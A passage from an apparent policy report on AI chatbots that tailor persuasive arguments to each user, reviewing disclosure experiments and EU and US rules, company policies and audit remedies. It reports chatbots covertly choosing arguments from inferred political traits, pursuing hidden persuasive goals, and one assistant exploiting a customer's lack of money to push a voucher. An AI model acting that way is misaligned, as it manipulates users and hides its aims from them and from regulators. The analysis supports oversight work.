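DISARM would also probably miss the tailoring in the carbon tax example. It looks for 17 tactics, such as flattery and false scarcity, and an accurate argument about regulation doesn't have to use any of them. DISARM could still reveal the hidden goal, which may have caused much of the effect in the experiment. Smith and colleagues tested the warning, tags, explanations and summary together, so they can't tell which part helped.

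### Consent, complaint and outside scrutiny

Disclosure may be worth requiring even if it does not weaken persuasion, because people have an interest in knowing how others are trying to influence them. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels can help people decide what to read, and Carrella and colleagues suggest that warnings could build support for regulation.

The argument from consent is sound, but a notice has to inform users. After the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored and let them exchange their choice for a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, including the group that had seen warnings and labels throughout. The labels had evidently not conveyed something that mattered to some people in that group. A company could still cite the labels as proof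 that its customers had agreed.

There is better evidence that disclosure leads people to object. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned of the chatbot's aim found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Labeling the chatbot as AI without disclosing its aim had no such effect. A campaign that expects this reaction has reason to avoid covert persuasion, but also to describe its aims as blandly as possible.

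An auditor can check a declared aim against the system prompt and the replies, even if users never read the declaration. A false declaration is also easier to penalise than a subtle choice of arguments. For these reasons, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. But if a model picked up tailoring in training and no one noticed, the operator can't declare it.

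## What the rules require

European law obliges chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but how much more a company must reveal depends mainly on who wants to persuade and who pays. Three versions of the carbon tax example show where the rules apply:

- A campaign chatbot: the campaign for the tax runs a chatbot under its own name, and the chatbot chooses its arguments to suit each visitor.
- A paid message: the campaign pays an assistant's developer to put a line in favour of the tax into answers about fuel bills.
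- An unpaid answer: nobody pays, but the assistant describes the tax more favourably to users it takes for left-leaning.

The table covers European Union rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and search engines, and the GDPR is the EU's data protection law.

| EU rule | Campaign chatbot | Paid message | Unpaid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertising regulation | Probably limits tailoring; requires labels if an outside firm provides the service for pay | User sees a label, the sponsor, the price and any targeting; researchers and journalists can ask for the same | Does not apply unless somebody designed the answer to influence a vote or a law |
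| AI Act, bans on manipulation | Apply only if significant harm is likely | Same | Same |
| AI Act, transparency | User learns that it is an AI | Same | Same |
| GDPR | User learns of the profiling and can request stored inferences | Same | Same |
| DSA | Does not normally apply | Public archive of ads, for ChatGPT from January 2027 | Risk assessment, audits and researcher access, for ChatGPT from January 2027, if they cover ordinary chat |

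### Political advertising in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) regulates political advertising. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from parties, candidates and campaign organisations, and any other message that is both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. A paid campaign for a carbon tax would therefore qualify if it were clearly linked to a bill or a referendum.

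The paid message is the simplest case. The assistant's developer would be the publisher, and would have to tell the user that the message was a political advertisement, who sponsored it, which vote or bill it concerned, and whether the developer had targeted it. A linked notice must give the amount paid and whether the money came from inside the EU. If the developer used personal data for targeting, it must also disclose the groups it targeted, the kinds of data it used, its reasons, and the role of AI. Approved researchers, journalists, election observers, civil society groups and rival politicians can request this information for free.

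A campaign that builds and runs its own chatbot avoids the labelling rules, which cover only paid services, but the limits on targeting still apply. If it hires a firm to run the chatbot, both sets of rules apply. It is debatable whether the rules cover a developer that only rents out its model. The regulation exempts ancillary services such as computing only if they have no direct influence on an advertisement's content, and in this case the model writes all of the content.

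A campaign may target people online only if it collected the data from them, they gave explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising, and the campaign does not profile anyone using sensitive data. Sensitive data means the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as political opinions, and the ban applies even if the person consents. For a European campaign, the ban would cover at least four of the ten traits that Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4: ethnicity, religion, party and ideology.

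An inference counts as sensitive data too, "regardless of whether that categorisation is true". A chatbot that inferred the haulier was a conservative would break the rule whether or not he is one, so an enforcer need not find out how he votes. With his consent, the campaign could use the fact that he runs a haulage firm, but not as a proxy for his politics.

It is less certain that choosing an argument during a conversation counts as "targeting". The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advertisement only to particular people, or to exclude them. Each tailored reply to the haulier probably counts as an advertisement addressed to him alone, because the regulation's preamble describes targeting as usually involving tailored content. A campaign could still argue that it didn't select him, since he opened the chat himself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB),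 which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, was still preparing guidance on this in March 2026. In a discussion paper, the EDPB (2026) asked companies how they distinguish "permissible personalisation and prohibited profiling".

The regulation could also let auditors compare different versions of a chatbot's pitch, which they can't do now. It requires a public European archive of online political advertisements and defines an advertisement as any single "instance" of political advertising. Read literally, this definition means that if a paid chatbot wrote 10,000 versions of its pitch, all 10,000 would have to go in the archive, where anybody could compare them. The versions might contain users' private details, though, so the archive would need a way to remove them.

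That archive did not yet exist in May 2026, according to *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026). Google and Meta had stopped accepting political advertising in the EU rather than comply, and Google had removed seven years of past European ads from its own archive. Political ads still appeared during Hungary's parliamentary election, but without the required labels. Fines for breaking the labelling rules can reach 6% of annual turnover, but each country sets its own penalties and there is no minimum. Bressanelli and Bernardi warn that companies might base themselves in the countries with the mildest penalties.

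An assistant's unpaid answer generally falls outside the regulation because nobody designed it to influence a vote. That purpose must be evident from factors such as the sponsor, content and timing, and an enforcer cannot infer it from the message's effect alone. An audit showing that an assistant leans toward each user's party would therefore not be enough to prove it. If a developer deliberately slanted its assistant's answers before a referendum, the limits on targeting could apply even without payment.

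### Manipulation and transparency under the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans two practices that could involve tailoring. One is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The other is exploiting a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the first ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, so manipulative behaviour that a model learned in training could violate it.

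Both bans require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the harms that the Commission's non-binding guidelines recognise: physical, psychological, financial and economic. Coming to support a carbon tax after reading accurate arguments is hard to classify as any of these. Political opinion is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, and the guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion.

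In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, one assistant used a customer's shortage of money to promote an airline voucher, which comes closer to breaking the law. The law firm Wiggin reports that the guidelines include a similar example, an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes for predatory financial products. One customer would lose only $270 by taking the voucher instead of the refund, but the scale of a practice, its cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people it affects also count under the guidelines.

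Article 50 requires telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Most of its requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). They apply to all three versions of the carbon tax example, but none of them requires the assistant to disclose a persuasive goal or tailoring. Developers must also mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect, but the mark doesn't show whom the text was written for. Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

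People must also be told when a system is recognising their emotions. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, so the virtual-reality chatbot that received heart rates and pupil sizes would probably need a notice. An assistant that worked out from what a user typed that he was worried about money would not need one.

The AI Act will impose stricter rules on systems built for campaigns. It classes a system as high-risk if its makers intend it to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, but exempts systems whose output the public never sees directly. Makers of these high-risk systems will have to document how the systems work and build in automatic logs, which would help an investigator reconstruct what a chatbot told different voters. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed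 these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules would cover a chatbot built for a carbon tax referendum, but might not cover one built to win support for a carbon tax bill in parliament. They wouldn't cover a general-purpose assistant, since its developer doesn't intend it for elections.

### Data protection and the Digital Services Act

The GDPR applies whether or not anybody pays or intends to persuade, so it is the most useful of these laws against answers that nobody paid for. When a company collects people's data, it must tell them what it will use the data for, and it needs explicit consent or another specific exception to profile them by political opinion. In Europe, these rules would apply to the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues found in specially protected categories.

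Users can also demand a copy of their personal data, including stored inferences, and have mistakes corrected. The haulier could learn that his assistant had saved a note describing him as a conservative, but he would probably learn nothing about a guess that existed only in the model's activations while it wrote a reply, because there would be no record to copy.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences for a person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that a system's choice of what to show somebody can be such a decision. An answer about a carbon tax is unlikely to qualify, but advice about benefits or legal rights might if it varied with who the assistant thought was asking and the user lost money as a result.

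*Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidelines that cover chatbot memory and were due for adoption in November 2026. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

The DSA also bans ads targeted using sensitive data, political or not. But that ban applies to online platforms, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so on a literal reading the ban doesn't cover it. The political advertising regulation would cover the carbon tax message, but not an ad that sold insurance to people ChatGPT inferred were ill. The GDPR would still require explicit consent for that targeting.

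ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires OpenAI, from January 2027, to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, undergo independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and publish an archive of its ads (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT across Europe. In October, Lower Saxony's data protection authority, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), warned of the privacy risks of personalised advertising in chatbots.

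These duties could cover even an unintentional slant in unpaid answers, because the risk assessment doesn't depend on intent. However, the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations don't use it. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat is a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagreed, an audit could cover an answer about the carbon tax that cited websites but leave out one that ChatGPT wrote without searching.

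The Commission may clarify some of this in its election guidelines. It began consulting on an update in November 2026, with a focus on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). The European Commission's own *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the DSA has not yet shown whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising are effective.

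### The United States

The United States has no federal law like the EU's ban on using sensitive data to target political messages. Most state laws on AI in politics concern fabricated images, audio or video of candidates, so they would not cover a text conversation consisting of accurate arguments.

California's 2018 bot law is more relevant to the campaign chatbot. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A campaign can comply by disclosing that the chatbot is a bot, without revealing that it tailors its arguments. The law defines "online" in terms of public websites and apps, so it may not cover the text messages CBS News describes. Maine requires businesses to tell customers about a chatbot they could mistake for a person, and Utah generally requires businesses to disclose a chatbot if a customer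 asks whether it is one, but both laws concern commerce rather than campaigning.

Federal election rules require a "paid for by" statement on ads placed for a fee on someone else's website or app if a political committee pays or the ad expressly supports or opposes a federal candidate. A party committee would have to name itself to the user, but an energy company that paid for an assistant to praise a carbon tax would not. Neither would have to explain why that user saw the message. Washington State requires companies that sell political ads to let the public see who paid for them and any demographic information the companies collected about the audience.

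Consumer-protection law covers some of the cases that other rules miss. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business whose statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. That includes an unlabelled ad presented as an assistant's own advice, at least when the ad sells a product. The agency has little authority over a campaign's arguments to voters. But if a developer promised customers that nobody could pay to influence its assistant's answers, then accepted payment to include a message about the carbon tax, the false promise could itself be deceptive.

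The unpaid answer breaks none of these rules unless the developer has made a false claim about it. A Californian user could at least look for the cause by asking the developer what it has inferred about them. The state's privacy law treats inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can request inferences a business generated itself. The law covers for-profit businesses, so it applies to a developer but usually not to a campaign.

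Congress has considered stronger rules. The Banning Microtargeted Political Ads Act, introduced in 2020 and again in 2021, would have stopped online platforms from using personal data, other than broad location, to target political ads. The AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024 would have required notices on ads with substantially AI-generated images, audio or video. Neither became law, and the 2024 bill would not have covered a chatbot's text. Any new disclosure law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from enforcing its online political advertising law against a group of news publishers, partly because the law forced them to publish information.

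### What the companies allow

Developers' contracts with operators are stricter than American law in some respects. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, so a campaign chatbot built on its models would break its terms even if the model would generate the argument. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign content with narrower bans on deceptive uses and on targeting voters. Google's December 2024 policy focuses on deception, including misleading claims about democratic processes, rather than on campaigning itself.

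OpenAI said in January 2026 that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It said it would label ads, keep them separate from the answers and not show them near political topics, and that users could turn off ad personalisation. In February, Anthropic said Claude would carry no ads.

Users cannot enforce most of these policies, and developers can change them at any time. The policies also have little effect on a campaign that runs an open model on its own servers. For unsponsored answers, companies mainly offer controls over what the assistant remembers, but these don't show how memory affected a particular answer.

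### Remedies and the evidence they would produce

#### A notice on tailored answers

An assistant could tell users when it had chosen its arguments to suit them. The EU already requires something similar for political advertising. Such a notice would give an enforcer a claim to check, as would the binding declarations of persuasive aims that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want.

Assistants adapt nearly every answer to the user, even if only to their vocabulary, so people would ignore a notice that appeared every time. A narrower duty could apply only when a trait such as politics or health changed the arguments or facts in an answer. But the developer would first have to test for such changes.

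#### A view of the inferred profile

An assistant could show users the traits it attributes to them, as the 2024 dashboard did. The EDPB's concern about the accuracy of inferences is also a reason to let people see and correct them. A dated record of the inferred traits would help an enforcer check whether the assistant's arguments changed when its profile of the user did.

Guesses an assistant makes about a user in the middle of a reply are harder to show than saved notes, even with probes. Showing them would also require the developer to store a list of sensitive guesses that it might otherwise never have written down, and anyone who got into the user's account could read it.

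#### An unpersonalised answer on request

The EDPB wants platforms to give equal prominence to recommendations that don't rely on profiling, not to push users toward the profiled version, and to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has the non-profiled option on. According to the EDPB's (2026) summary of its consultation, some respondents welcomed the call for equal prominence, while business groups focused on the practical difficulties of the guidelines as a whole. An assistant could follow the same principle by offering a button to regenerate an answer without using the user's name, location or stored memories about them.

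The haulier could learn little from one pair of answers, but an enforcer could compare thousands of pairs using the Princeton researchers' method. The unpersonalised answer might be less useful, particularly for advice that depends on the user's circumstances. The user's writing style and any hidden instructions would still affect it.

#### Access for independent auditors

With access to system prompts and logs and a way to replay questions, auditors could detect when an assistant answers users differently and find out why. The DSA's audits and researcher access are a start, and the register of operators' goals that Jiang and colleagues propose would go further.

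Companies can reasonably object that conversations are private and system prompts may contain trade secrets. Most of this problem can be avoided if outsiders design the tests and the developer runs them and reports only totals. The developer could still run a test badly or on a cleaned-up version of the product, so a regulator would need the power to inspect the records and repeat the test.

This is the most valuable of the four remedies, because the other three rely on the company to report its own behaviour correctly. But it works only if the records exist. The EU's political advertising regulation makes publishers keep their notices for seven years, while an assistant's answer can depend on a system prompt, a model version and a set of memories that all change within weeks. Developers could keep old prompts and models for years without much risk to privacy, but keeping everyone's old memories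 would conflict with the principle of collecting no more data than necessary. Regulators could ask for those only from a sample of users who agreed.
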